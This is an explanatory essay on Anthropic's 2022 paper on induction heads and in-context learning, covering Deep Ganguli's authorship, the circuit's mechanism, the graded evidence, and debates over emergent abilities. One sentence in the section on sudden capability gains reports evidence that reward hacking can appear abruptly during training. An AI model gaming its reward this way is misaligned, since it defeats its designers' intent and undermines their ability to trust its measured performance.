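# Deep Ganguli and Anthropic's 2022 paper on induction heads

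## What does the paper claim, and what was Deep Ganguli's part in it?

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) proposed that one simple circuit, the induction head, may account for most of a large language model's ability to use earlier text to predict later text. The researchers also found that this ability appears abruptly, early in training, at the same time as the circuit.

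Deep Ganguli is one of the paper's 26 authors, all at Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude models. The authors described their evidence as "preliminary and indirect" and wrote only that induction heads "might" be the mechanism behind the majority of in-context learning, their term for this use of earlier text. Their six arguments are strong for very small models but mostly correlational for large ones.

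### How a language model works

A language model takes a stretch of text and gives every possible next token a probability. A token is a word or a piece of a word, and the models in this paper had a vocabulary of 65,536 tokens. Developers train the model on a huge body of text. The model predicts the next token, and an algorithm compares the prediction with the actual next token and adjusts the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output. The weights stop changing when training ends.

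The usual measure of error is the loss, the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the right token, measured in nats. A probability of 50% gives a loss of 0.69 nats, 10% gives 2.3, and 1% gives 4.6. Blind guessing among 65,536 tokens would give a loss of about 11 nats each time. Because the scale is logarithmic, subtracting one loss from another amounts to dividing one probability by another, which makes the paper's main number easier to interpret.

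The models in the paper are transformers, the same design as GPT-3. A transformer keeps a long list of numbers for each position in the text and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer normally contains attention heads and an MLP (multilayer perceptron). An attention head copies information from earlier positions to the current one, while the MLP processes each position separately. Both add their results to that position's list, so a head in a later layer can use what a head in an earlier layer wrote there. The largest model Olsson and colleagues studied had 40 layers with 40 attention heads in each, and about 13 billion weights.

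Training produces a network's weights but no explanation of them. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out what computations the trained network performs. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, compared it to turning a compiled program back into readable source code. They began with toy transformers that had attention heads but no MLPs. With no layers, such a model can only learn which token tends to follow the current one, such as "Obama" after "Barack". One layer of attention adds fixed rules of the kind "if A appeared earlier and the current token is B, then C is more likely". With two layers, heads in the second can build on heads in the first, and the researchers found induction heads in these two-layer models. Given "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", an induction head finds what followed "cat" the first time and raises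 the probability of "sat". The same rule works for words that never appeared next to each other in the training data.

Elhage and colleagues left out the MLPs because they had had little success understanding them, and they called this omission a major weakness of their work. Full-scale language models have MLPs and dozens of layers, so in the follow-up paper Olsson and colleagues could not trace the circuits weight by weight. Instead, they studied 34 models over the course of training, and in the small ones they also removed attention heads one at a time to see what got worse. They compared this to how neuroscientists learn about a brain from its development and its injuries.

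Anthropic published the 2021 paper on its Transformer Circuits website on December 22 of that year, and the induction-heads paper there on March 8, 2022. The authors posted the induction-heads paper to the preprint server arXiv that September. Neel Nanda, who co-authored both papers, introduces it in *A Walkthrough of In-Context Learning and Induction Heads* as the second in a series aimed at reverse engineering transformers.

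### Two meanings of in-context learning

Researchers use "in-context learning" to mean two things, and the claim about induction heads is easy to misread without knowing which meaning applies. In both, a model predicts better because of the text it has been given, with no change to its weights.

The better-known meaning of in-context learning comes from the GPT-3 paper. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) put worked examples of a task into the prompt, typically between 10 and 100, and then gave GPT-3 a new case to complete. On TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, GPT-3 answered 64.3% correctly with no examples, 68.0% with one and 71.2% in the few-shot setting. Brown and colleagues left open whether the model learns a new task from the examples or just recognizes one from its training. Many people still take the term to mean few-shot learning. The textbook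 *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), for example, introduces in-context learning as learning to solve new problems from demonstrations in the prompt.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, recorded a model's loss at each position in 1,024-token stretches of ordinary web text, without using any tasks. The loss fell roughly as a power law of the position, quickly over the first tokens and then more and more slowly. Tom Brown and Jared Kaplan, who were first authors on these two papers, are also among the induction-heads paper's 26 authors.

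Olsson and colleagues adopted Kaplan's meaning. Their in-context learning score is the average loss on the 50th token of a text minus the average loss on the 500th. (Their formal definition subtracts in the opposite order, but they report the results as positive numbers.) The first 50 tokens are enough for a model to identify basic things such as the language and the type of document, and the 500th is near the end of the 512-token texts they used. They acknowledged that the two positions were somewhat arbitrary, but found that other choices led to the same conclusions.

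We should expect some fall in loss from language itself. The entropy of the next token, which is the lowest average loss any predictor could reach, cannot rise when the predictor sees more of the preceding text. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) builds on this fact by splitting a model's loss into steps, each one the change that comes from seeing one more token. If the statistics of the text do not drift with position, the score of Olsson and colleagues is the sum of the 450 steps between the 50th token and the 500th. The loss of a model that cannot use distant tokens stays above the entropy however much text the model has, so the score can reflect the model as well as the text.

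In the models with more than one layer, the score was below 0.15 nats very early in training and settled at roughly 0.4. Since e^0.4 is about 1.5, a score of 0.4 means that the model gives the right token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50, for example 30% instead of 20%. At 0.15 nats, the ratio is only 1.16. The scores are averages over logarithms, so individual tokens can differ greatly from them. If nine tokens in ten gained nothing and the tenth went from a probability of 1% to 55%, the score would also be 0.4. A circuit that copies repeated phrases should produce a pattern closer to this uneven one.

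The advantage of this score is its generality. Nobody has to decide which tasks count, and the authors noted that overall loss correlates, on average, with task performance. The drawback, which they also acknowledged, is that the score does not isolate any particular behavior.

Brown and colleagues found that the benefit of worked examples often grew with the size of the model, but the score hardly changes with size. A two-layer model and the 13-billion-weight model both end up near 0.4. The larger model predicts better at every position, but it builds most of its lead within the first ten tokens, so the lead is already there at position 50 and cancels out in the subtraction. Olsson and colleagues suggested that 0.4 nats is harder to gain from a lower starting loss, which is plausible. Even so, a score that is the same for a small model and one thousands of times larger cannot measure what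 makes larger models better at few-shot tasks, so induction heads could produce nearly all of the score and still explain only part of few-shot learning.

The authors studied in-context learning because of its implications for safety. A model that adapts to its context is harder to predict after a long context, even if its weights haven't changed. Some researchers had also speculated that in-context learning might rely on mesa-optimization, in which a trained network runs its own optimization process. Olsson and colleagues reported no evidence of this.

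### What the record shows about Ganguli

Ganguli is listed 13th of the 26 authors, in a run of 13 names ordered alphabetically from Amanda Askell to Kamal Ndousse, so his position reflects his surname. He is not among the three authors whom Olsson and colleagues marked as core research contributors (Catherine Olsson, Nelson Elhage and Neel Nanda) or the four they marked as core infrastructure contributors (Nicholas Joseph, Nova DasSarma, Tom Henighan and Ben Mann).

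The paper ends with a fairly detailed statement of who did what, which does not mention Ganguli. According to the statement, Olsson did most of the work, with mentorship from Chris Olah. Olah first noticed the bump that induction heads leave in the training loss, in a two-layer model, and connected it to in-context learning. Olsson led the data collection and analysis. Olsson, Olah and Elhage drafted the text, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggested organizing it as a series of arguments. The statement names 16 of the 26 authors. It covers everyone else only in general terms: others at Anthropic improved the research ideas, other staff made "miscellaneous contributions" to the writing, and most of the technical staff helped build the training systems. Ganguli may have done any of these things.

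There is a little more detail about Ganguli's work on the 2021 paper, which he also co-authored. Elhage and colleagues named him among six people who improved its exposition by testing explanations and giving feedback on them. It would be a guess to say he did the same for the 2022 paper.

Ganguli's main work is on the societal impacts of AI, not induction heads. He has a doctorate in computational neuroscience from New York University and was the founding research director of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI. Field (2025), in *It's their job to keep AI from destroying everything*, reports that the GPT-3 paper worried him one night in May 2020 because the model did things he had never thought possible for AI and the scaling data showed no sign of a slowdown. He describes himself as a research scientist at Anthropic who started and leads its societal impacts team. The Verge, which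 published Field's profile, reported that the team had nine people and that Ganguli sees his job as finding "inconvenient truths" about AI that companies have reasons not to publicize.

At Anthropic he has been first author of papers on red teaming, in which people attack a language model to find harmful outputs, and on whether models can correct morally objectionable answers when asked. He has also worked on discrimination in model decisions, how persuasive models are, public input into the principles that guide a model, and Clio, a system for studying how people use Claude while protecting their privacy. In March 2026 Anthropic brought the societal impacts team and two others into a new Anthropic Institute under Jack Clark, another of the 26 authors. Anthropic's *Societal Impacts* page lists interpretability as a separate research team.

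Ganguli does not seem to have commented publicly on the induction-heads paper. The paper he led that is closest to it in subject came out a month earlier and discusses why the capabilities of large models are hard to predict.

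## How does an induction head work, and what ties it to in-context learning?

An induction head relies on another attention head in an earlier layer, the previous-token head, which marks each position with the token that came before it. Olsson and colleagues illustrated the result with the first paragraph of *Harry Potter and the Philosopher's Stone*, in which the phrase "The Dursleys" appears several times. Their models split the phrase into the four tokens "The", "D", "urs" and "leys".

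At every position, an attention head computes a query, a key and a value, each a short list of numbers. The query represents what to look for from the current position, and the keys represent the information at each earlier position that the query is matched against. The head compares the query with every key, divides its attention among the positions according to how well they match, and copies their values in those proportions. The induction circuit relies on the fact that a position's key and value can carry different information.

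Suppose the model has read "The Dursleys" once and has now reached "urs" for the second time.

1. At the first "leys", the previous-token head has attended one position back and recorded there that the preceding token was "urs".
2. At the second "urs", the induction head's query looks for a position marked with "urs". The best match is the first "leys".
3. The induction head attends to that position, copies the token it finds there, "leys", and raises its probability as the next token.

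Elhage and colleagues called the shifted key the central trick. Each key describes the token one place back, so when the head matches the current token against the keys, it attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence. If nothing matches, it attends to a special token at the start of the text and does nothing. The passage also contains the singular "Dursley", so a head that matches only on "urs" will presumably attend to some positions with the wrong ending. Olsson and colleagues often saw induction heads that match several preceding tokens, which should help here.

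*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) divides the circuit into five computations: attending to the previous token, copying it, reading the right information in the later layer, matching, and copying to the output. It attributes the circuit's abrupt formation to interactions among three groups of these computations.

There is more than one way to build the circuit. In GPT-2, Olsson and colleagues saw signs of a version in which the earlier head finds the previous "urs" and passes on its position, and the induction head then attends to the position after it. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of mechanistic interpretability, the mechanism gets more complicated in larger models with MLPs but still works by matching and retrieving.

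### Why one layer is not enough

In a single-layer model, the key at "leys" can only contain information about "leys" and its position. It can't include the fact that "urs" came before, so no head can attend to "leys" because it follows "urs".

One-layer models also copy, but more crudely. Elhage and colleagues found that 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model mostly copied earlier tokens to places where the training data's statistics made them plausible. This leads to odd mistakes, because a head that makes both "keep in mind" and "keep at bay" more likely must also make "keep in bay" more likely.

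In *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) proved that a one-layer transformer must grow in proportion to the length of the text if it is to find what followed the previous occurrence of the current token in every possible text. A two-layer transformer can do this with a size that grows with the logarithm of the length. They measured size as the number of heads, times the length of the list of numbers the transformer keeps at each position, times the number of bits of precision.

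The proof uses a communication problem. Alice has a string of *k* bits, and Bob wants to know one of them. Alice doesn't know which one, so she has to send him at least *k* bits. This problem can be written as a text that contains Alice's bits, with a marker just before the bit Bob wants and the same marker again at the end. A transformer that can do the induction task will output that bit. But in a one-layer transformer, each position contributes separately to the final average, so Alice can add up the contributions of her bits and send Bob only the totals. With a small transformer, these totals would take fewer than *k* bits, which is impossible. The proof rules out only perfect performance on every text, so a small one-layer model could still get some of the benefit on ordinary writing.

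### The test for an induction head

Since the weights of models with MLPs are so hard to read, Olsson and colleagues defined induction heads by behavior. An induction head must do two things on a repeated sequence of random tokens:

- **Prefix matching:** it attends to earlier tokens that came right after a copy of the current token.
- **Copying:** it raises the probability of the token it attends to.

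To measure prefix matching, the researchers generated 25 random tokens, repeated the sequence four times, and calculated the average share of attention that went to the correct positions. Because the tokens were random, a head couldn't score well by relying on which words usually go together. A head that spread its attention evenly would score about 0.03, and a perfect one would score 1. The copying score runs from −1 to 1 and measures how much the head favors the attended token over the others in the sequence.

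The definition covers any head that behaves this way, whatever its mechanism. In small attention-only models, the scores agreed well with measurements taken from the weights. Large models had no such check, so a high score there shows what a head does on random tokens, but not how it does so or what else it does on real text.

### The authors' own grading of their evidence

Olsson and colleagues made six arguments that induction heads are behind in-context learning, and graded each one. They separated the modest claim that induction heads contribute some of it from the bolder claim that they contribute most of it. This is their overall assessment, which takes the strongest argument in each case:

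| Claim | Small attention-only models | Small models with MLPs | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads contribute some in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| Induction heads contribute the majority | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

The bottom right cell matters most for the models people use. Only one of the six arguments, the timing argument, was rated "medium" there. The others were weaker for large models or did not apply to them.

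### 1. Induction heads and in-context learning appear together

Models with more than one layer went through a phase change, a short stretch of training in which induction heads formed and the in-context learning score rose from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4, where it stayed. The loss also briefly fell faster than before, which left a visible bump in the training curve. Before the phase change, predictions largely stopped improving after about the 50th token of a text, but afterwards they kept improving past that point. One-layer models showed none of these changes.

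For every snapshot, the researchers also recorded the loss on each of the same 10,000 tokens, then reduced that list of losses to a point on a two-dimensional plot. Each model's path across the plot during training turned sharply at the phase change, again except for the one-layer models.

Olsson and colleagues placed the phase change at 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training in their main argument, and at about 1 to 3 billion for the small models. For a large model, the first window is perhaps 1–2% of the way through training. Neither window should be taken as a general rule. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider, 2025) found that the number of texts per training update and their length predicted when induction heads form, while model size made no significant difference. Anthropic's small and large models had the same context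 length and, early in training, about a million tokens per update, so their phase changes should come at similar times.

In the Harry Potter passage, the model became much better over the phase change at predicting "leys" in a repeated "The Dursleys". It also became worse at predicting "Potter" the first time "Mrs Potter" appears, because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before. I think the mistake is better evidence of copying, since many kinds of progress would help with a repeated name, but copying specifically would lead to this error.

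 Olsson and colleagues offered the passage only as an anecdote.

The researchers ruled out some simple explanations for the phase change. It did not line up with the scheduled reduction in weight decay, a training setting, and it also appeared when they trained small models only on books. The learning rate did finish ramping up at 1.5 billion tokens, during the phase change in small models, but the one-layer models had the same schedule and no phase change.

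More than 75% of the final in-context learning score forms during the phase change, and it is tempting to credit all of that to induction heads. The authors gave three reasons for caution:

- **Few snapshots.** They had 200 snapshots of each small model but only 14 or 15 of each large one, spaced so that the number of training steps doubled each time. Going from 2.5 to 5 billion tokens is a single doubling, so the window contains only about one snapshot of a large model. Two changes could happen well apart within it and still look simultaneous.
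- **A shared cause.** The phase change might be the point at which a model learns to combine heads from different layers at all. That would make induction heads possible, along with other circuits that also improve the score.
- **A constant score.** The model keeps getting better at the 50th token after the phase change, so holding the gap at 0.4 nats may take new mechanisms. The case that induction heads do most of the work is therefore firmer at the phase change than at the end of training.

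### 2. Making induction heads easier to form

A stronger test is to change something and see whether both effects move together. Olsson and colleagues altered the architecture so that a single layer could do the job of the whole circuit. In this "smeared key" design, each head blends the key at position *j* with the key one position back:

$$\text{new key}_j = s \cdot \text{key}_j + (1 - s) \cdot \text{key}_{j-1}$$

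During training, the model learns a separate value of *s*, between 0 and 1, for each head. When *s* is close to 0, the key at "leys" is almost entirely the key for "urs", so the head can work without a previous-token head.

If induction heads drive the jump in in-context learning, one-layer models with modified keys should show the jump too. They did, and the two-layer model with modified keys went through its phase change earlier than an otherwise identical model with ordinary keys.

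This is good evidence that one-layer models lacked the access they needed to the preceding token. It is less specific to induction heads than it looks, because smeared keys should also help with anything else that depends on pairs of neighboring tokens. The researchers tried the design only with one and two layers, and they concluded that induction heads are the "minimal mechanism" for a large gain, which allows for other mechanisms in bigger models.

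Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2024) extended a similar idea in *KV Shifting Attention Enhances Language Modeling* by shifting the values as well as the keys. One layer of their design learned an artificial induction task faster than two standard layers, and they reported better language modeling in models with up to 19 billion parameters. Making induction easier therefore seems to help large models too, but these results don't measure how much of their in-context learning comes from induction.

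### 3. Removing heads from small models

The most direct evidence comes from more than 50,000 ablations in the small models, each removing a single attention head. In attention-only models, induction heads appeared to account for almost all of the in-context learning score from the start of the phase change to the end of training.

The researchers first ran the model intact and recorded where every head attended. Then they ran it again with one head's output set to zero, while forcing all the other heads to attend to the same places as before. Removing a previous-token head this way does not stop the induction head from finding its match, so the effect measured for the induction head is one that the two heads produce together.

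Removing most of the other heads increased the in-context learning score. The authors suggest this is because some tokens can be predicted either from general knowledge or from the context. If removing a head damages the model's general knowledge, the context has more left to contribute, so a higher score does not always mean a better model.

In attention-only models, the output is nearly a sum of the individual heads' contributions, so removing a head is a fair way to measure its share. MLPs complicate this measurement because removing a head can disrupt an MLP simply by changing its usual input, and another head can compensate for the missing one. In a six-layer model with MLPs, one induction head had the opposite effect on the in-context learning score from the rest, which the authors could not explain.

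The paper includes no such ablations for the full-scale models, so the most ambitious part of the claim lacks the strongest kind of evidence. The compute needed for a complete set grows with roughly the 1.33 power of model size, so testing a model 1,000 times larger takes about 10,000 times as much compute.

### 4. Induction heads that do more than copy

Literal copying can't explain how a model translates a sentence or picks up a new pattern. For induction heads to account for most in-context learning, they would also have to match things that are merely similar. Olsson and colleagues looked for such heads in their 13-billion-parameter model and presented three examples:

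| Head | Layer (of 40) | Copying score | Prefix-matching score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal copying | 21 | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Translation | 7 | 0.20 | 0.85 |
| Pattern matching | 8 (26 in the text) | 0.69 | 0.94 |

The researchers tested the translation head on the same sentence in English, French and German. At each point in a translation, the head attended to the word in the earlier language whose translation should come next, even when the word order differed. The head had a low copying score and did not always directly raise the probability of the right word. The researchers guessed that later layers process its output.

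To test the pattern-matching head, the researchers wrote lines such as "June grape: 1" and "blue pear: 3", in which the number depends on whether the first word is a month or a color and whether the second is an animal or a fruit. At the colon, the head put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the correct type. Evenly spread attention would have put about 25% there, since the four types were equally common. The task is close to few-shot learning because the model can work out the numbering only from the examples.

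These heads show that the same component can both pass the random-token test and do something more abstract. But the researchers picked them by hand and did not remove them to see whether the model could still translate or label the lines. They rated this argument as showing only plausibility.

### 5. Reading the mechanism from the weights

In a two-layer attention-only model, the weights alone provide evidence of how induction heads work. Elhage and colleagues had multiplied out the weights along the paths through the circuit. One of the resulting matrices determines which tokens match, and another determines which tokens the head makes more likely. For induction heads, the eigenvalues of both matrices were overwhelmingly positive, which is strong evidence, though not proof, that a token mostly matches itself and raises its own probability.

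An induction head should improve predictions as a text gets longer, because it has more earlier examples to draw on. In such a small model, there is also no other obvious explanation for the improvement. The main alternative is simple copying heads, but one-layer models have those too and never make the same gain.

The argument is strong evidence that induction heads contribute to in-context learning, but even for small attention-only models, the authors rated it "weak" as support for the claim that these heads account for most of it. For the more abstract heads in large models, they could only suggest that the same mechanism works on richer information.

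### 6. Extending the conclusion to large models

The last argument is an extrapolation from small models to large ones. Both go through a similar phase change, form induction heads, end up with about the same in-context learning score and trace similar paths on the plot of losses. Olsson and colleagues reasoned that if large models relied on a different mechanism, it would probably have left some visible sign, and they saw none.

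One answer is that the score barely changes with model size, so it might not reveal a difference. The authors also noted that larger models have many more heads, and so more ways to combine them across layers. If all of these combinations become possible during the phase change, they suggested, then above some model size other circuits could together contribute more than induction heads without changing the curves much.

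## What does the phase change tell us about sudden capability gains?

In February 2022, a month before the induction-heads paper came out, Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues argued in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* that a large model's average loss is predictable but its specific abilities are not. The phase change shows that researchers can sometimes trace a sudden gain to a particular circuit. However, the jumps that Ganguli and colleagues described appear as models get larger, while induction heads form early in the training of almost any model.

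### Predictable loss, unpredictable abilities

Developers can estimate a planned model's average loss from its size, its training data and the computing power they will use. This makes large models a safer investment, but it doesn't tell anyone which tasks the model will be able to do. Ganguli and colleagues gave three examples from earlier work:

| Task | Models | Smaller models | Larger models |
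|---|---|---|---|
| Three-digit addition | GPT-3 | Under 1% correct below 6 billion parameters | 8% at 13 billion, 80% at 175 billion |
| MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test | DeepMind's Gopher | Under 30% below 6 billion (guessing gives 25%) | 60% at 280 billion |
| Writing programs | Google models | 6% of programs correct at 68 billion | 13% at 138 billion |

The average can stay smooth despite jumps like these because each task is a tiny part of what a model does. The authors compared this to the weather, which varies more from day to day than the seasonal average does. They did not know when or why the jumps happen.

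Ganguli ran the experiments in this part of the paper. In one, he asked models with up to 52 billion parameters to predict whether defendants in Florida would reoffend, a task he and his co-authors thought no one should give a language model. The largest model was right 63% of the time, close to the 66% of COMPAS, a risk-scoring algorithm. When the prompt mentioned race, the model's false alarm rate was 2.21 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones, compared with 1.92 times for COMPAS. The new harms the paper measured were unexpected, since nobody had built the models to predict reoffending, but they were not abrupt. The racial disparity rose smoothly with model size, and so did the toxicity of generated text in another test.

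Ganguli and colleagues' policy proposals included research into abrupt jumps in capability. In their experience, jumps affected a minority of tasks but were not especially rare. They wanted to know how often jumps occur, on what kinds of task, why, and whether there are warning signs. They suggested mechanistic interpretability as one way to find out, citing the 2021 paper by Elhage and colleagues. Anthropic's policy memo *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* repeated the request in September 2022, without mentioning induction heads.

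Ganguli's paper has 30 authors, including all 26 from the induction-heads paper. One of them is Chris Olah, whom the contribution statement credits with insights into how capabilities can emerge abruptly at different scales. The two papers also share a theme, but the induction-heads paper does not cite Ganguli's, and there is no evidence of a closer link, such as it being a direct response to his request.

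### Ganguli's public comments

Ganguli returned to the subject in an interview for Quanta Magazine's *The Unpredictable Abilities Emerging From Large AI Models* (2023). He said GPT-3's ability to solve problems without task-specific training "led me to drop what I was doing and get more involved." He also said researchers cannot tell in which applications a capacity for harm will arise, or whether it will do so smoothly.

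His example of an abrupt harm came from BBQ, a test of social bias, on which he said "larger models abruptly become more biased." He added that telling a model not to rely on stereotypes made its answers less biased, so some emergent abilities might help reduce harm.

Ganguli also said that emergent behavior is hard to study in practice because "you have to have a case in mind," and researchers don't know which abilities or limitations will appear until they have studied the effects of scale. He did not mention induction heads in the interview.

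### Jumps with size and jumps during training

Olsson and colleagues argued that the phase change is worth studying for safety because, if abilities can form abruptly, so can undesired or dangerous behavior, which would give researchers and society less time to prepare. They cited evidence that reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing what its designers wanted, can appear suddenly.

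In making this argument, "In-context Learning and Induction Heads" groups abilities that form as a model trains with abilities that appear as models get larger. It later says more specifically that the phase change most resembles "grokking", in which a small network, partway through training, jumps from guessing at random to solving every case of a problem. Ganguli and colleagues had also mentioned grokking, but only in a footnote, as similar behavior during the training of a single model.

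Researchers can find jumps that come with model size by comparing finished models of different sizes, but to find a jump during training they compare snapshots of the same model. Comparing Anthropic's finished full-scale models, which ranged from 13 million to 13 billion parameters, would have missed the phase change because all of them had gone through it early in training and ended up with about the same in-context learning score.

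The closest thing to a size threshold is the step from one layer to two. Kaplan and colleagues had found that one-layer transformers follow different scaling laws from deeper ones, and Olsson and colleagues thought the lack of induction heads could plausibly explain the difference. But this threshold depends on the model's design rather than its parameter count, because a one-layer model with smeared keys also goes through the phase change. It does little to explain why GPT-3 could add three-digit numbers at 175 billion parameters but mostly could not at 13 billion, since both versions had dozens of layers.

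The phase change is also much broader than the jumps in Ganguli's examples. It leaves a visible bump in the loss averaged over all kinds of text, whereas Olsson and colleagues say the effect of learning arithmetic would be "microscopic" on the same curve. A developer who watched only the average loss could notice induction heads forming but miss a new and dangerous skill.

The explanation in terms of a circuit does carry over. As far as Olsson and colleagues knew, theirs was the first mechanistic account of a phase change in machine learning. They compared scaling laws to thermodynamics and circuits to individual particles, and hoped the phase change could help connect the two levels, as statistical physics does. Their account is a reason to look for circuits behind other jumps, though we can't tell from one case how many of them have such a cause.

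### Are the jumps real?

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied that most of these jumps in ability come from how researchers score the answers. They quoted Ganguli's paper as an example of the claims they were disputing.

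Suppose a model with *N* parameters gets each token of an answer right with probability *p(N)*, which rises smoothly with size. If the answer has *L* tokens and only a perfect answer counts, then, treating the tokens as independent,

$$\text{accuracy}(N) \approx p(N)^L$$

We can try this on GPT-3's addition scores by treating each answer as three independent digits. Accuracies of 1%, 8% and 80% would then mean getting each digit right about 22%, 43% and 93% of the time. Measured this way, the apparent leap becomes a fairly steady increase as the model grows 29-fold. Digits are not really independent, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledged about tokens in general, but the example shows how much the scoring rule can matter.

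They tested the idea on GPT-3 models, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. With exact scoring, performance on longer answers jumped as the models got larger. When they rescored the same outputs by the number of wrong tokens, it improved smoothly. They also generated more test questions and found that even small models did better than chance under exact scoring. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks for language models, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two measures, exact match and multiple choice.

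All three of Ganguli's examples use all-or-nothing scoring, so the objection applies to them directly. It is strongest for addition, which Schaeffer and colleagues tested in a closely related form.

In Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* (2024), Jason Wei replied that for arithmetic, the right answer is all that matters. This seems correct for anyone deciding whether a model is useful or dangerous, even if the underlying improvement was gradual. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, pointed out that Schaeffer and colleagues had not explained how to predict which measures will jump, or when. Alex Tamkin of Anthropic said that some jumps remain even with continuous measures.

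Tamkin's view has some experimental support. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reported tests of partly trained models on MMLU and C-Eval, another multiple-choice test. The researchers scored the models by accuracy and by two continuous measures, including the probability given to the correct answer. On all three, performance rose above chance only once the model's overall training loss fell below a threshold. The researchers proposed defining emergence by loss instead of size, which would put jumps that come with increasing model size and jumps during training on the same scale.

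This proposal doesn't seem to fit induction heads very well, because models of very different sizes form them after similar amounts of training, when their losses presumably differ.

Chance in training may also matter. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) found that separate training runs with the same data and settings could split into two groups, one that had learned a concept and one that had not. The split was sometimes visible even in continuous measures of loss. A sudden gain as models get larger could therefore reflect a rising chance that a run succeeds, and whether a series of models improves suddenly or steadily could depend on the random starting point. Repeated runs of large models are expensive, so the researchers used toy models and partly reset language models. The suddenness of emergent abilities was still contested in October 2026, according to the overview *Agentic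 Large Language Models*.

The metric objection is much weaker against the phase change itself. The in-context learning score is based on loss, which falls with every increase in the probability of the right token, and the loss curve itself bends during the phase change. Schaeffer and colleagues assume that loss changes smoothly as models grow, but they don't address whether it does so during training.

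However, their warning that too few measurements can make a gradual change look sudden still applies to the large models, because Anthropic had few snapshots of them. The evidence for an abrupt change is better for the small models.

### Can researchers explain or forecast the jump?

Induction heads form suddenly partly because they depend on several interacting computations. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh and colleagues studied these computations by training small transformers on artificial data while holding selected parts of the computation fixed. A part that helps little by itself becomes valuable once the others are in place, so the whole circuit can improve quickly after a long period with little visible progress.

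Forecasting has also improved. Aoyama and colleagues trained models with 50 to 350 million parameters on up to a billion tokens of web text, and also analyzed existing models with up to 7 billion. They varied the number of texts per training update (*B*) and the length of each text in tokens, or context size (*C*), and found that induction heads begin to form after roughly this many tokens:

$$N \approx e^{13.26}\,B^{0.63}\,C^{0.38}$$

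When the texts are twice as long, induction heads therefore form after about 30% more tokens but about 35% fewer updates, because each update contains twice as many tokens. Predicted and observed token counts had a correlation of 0.986. Six of the configurations each gave similar results from three random starting points, so the timing of induction heads seems more regular than the abilities in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*.

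Anthropic's small models offer a rough check on the formula. They had a context size of 8,192 tokens and trained on about a million tokens per update, so the formula predicts about 0.4 billion tokens. Olsson and colleagues saw the phase change at 1 to 3 billion. Some of the gap may come from definitions, since the formula marks the start of the rise. Anthropic's texts were also longer than most of those used to derive the formula, and its learning rate was still increasing when the phase change began. Even so, a developer with a different training setup should probably treat the formula as a rough guide.

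The effect of text length also depends on the task. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat and colleagues, 2025) analyzed a simplified transformer on a minimal artificial task and found that the time until an induction head emerges grows with the square of the context length. Aoyama and colleagues discussed a similar conflict between their results and another study of an artificial task. A longer text makes the right earlier token harder to find, but in natural language it also contains more repeated phrases to learn from. In their experiments, the additional repeated phrases and the larger number of tokens per update appeared to outweigh the added difficulty.

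Repetition in the training data also determines whether induction heads form at all. Aoyama and colleagues generated texts in which they controlled how often a token recurred and how often the same token followed it again. When the same token followed only 10% of the time, induction heads never formed, however often the first token recurred. In models trained on natural text, induction heads did not form with contexts of 16 tokens or fewer. But Tom Lieberum, who commented on the 2022 paper as an outside researcher, had seen models learn induction easily from artificial texts with a context length of only four. Like Aoyama's results, this suggests that the content of the data matters more than any fixed minimum length.

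Induction heads also strengthened more gradually with shorter contexts or fewer repeated pairs, so even this well-studied jump is not equally abrupt under all conditions.

Aoyama and colleagues also found a small version of the advance warning Ganguli had asked for. Their measures of individual attention heads always rose before the model became accurate at completing repeated sequences. Part of the delay comes from the scoring, because accuracy does not improve until the right token becomes the model's top choice, even if it has already climbed from last place to second. The warning was short, and the researchers knew which circuit to look for, whereas there is no equivalent measure to watch for an ability that nobody has thought to test.

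## Has the claim about in-context learning held up?

Later experiments support the claims that induction heads are common in language models and that they contribute to in-context learning. The stronger claim, that they account for most in-context learning in large models, has not held up for few-shot learning, which depends more on another kind of attention head. It has held up better on the measure Olsson and colleagues used, the fall in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens of a text.

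### The first reactions

Olsson and colleagues invited comments from outside researchers who were also studying induction heads, and published two replies with the paper. Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, reported that his group reliably found induction heads in two-layer attention-only models. To check its understanding, the group replaced a head's attention scores with an idealized pattern and measured the loss. On the group's scale, 0% is as bad as removing the head and 100% is as good as leaving it alone.

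Attending only to the previous token recovered 99% of the previous-token head's benefit. For the induction head, a rule based only on exact matches of the current token recovered about 65%, and letting it match two tokens in a row raised that to about 75%. So even in a model this simple, these rules didn't account for about a quarter of the induction head's benefit.

Tom Lieberum, then a master's student at the University of Amsterdam, applied the paper's behavioral test to GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, two families of public models. He found likely induction heads, mostly from the middle layers onward. When the input repeated the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, one head in the largest GPT-2 attended from nearly every repeated token to the token that had followed it the first time.

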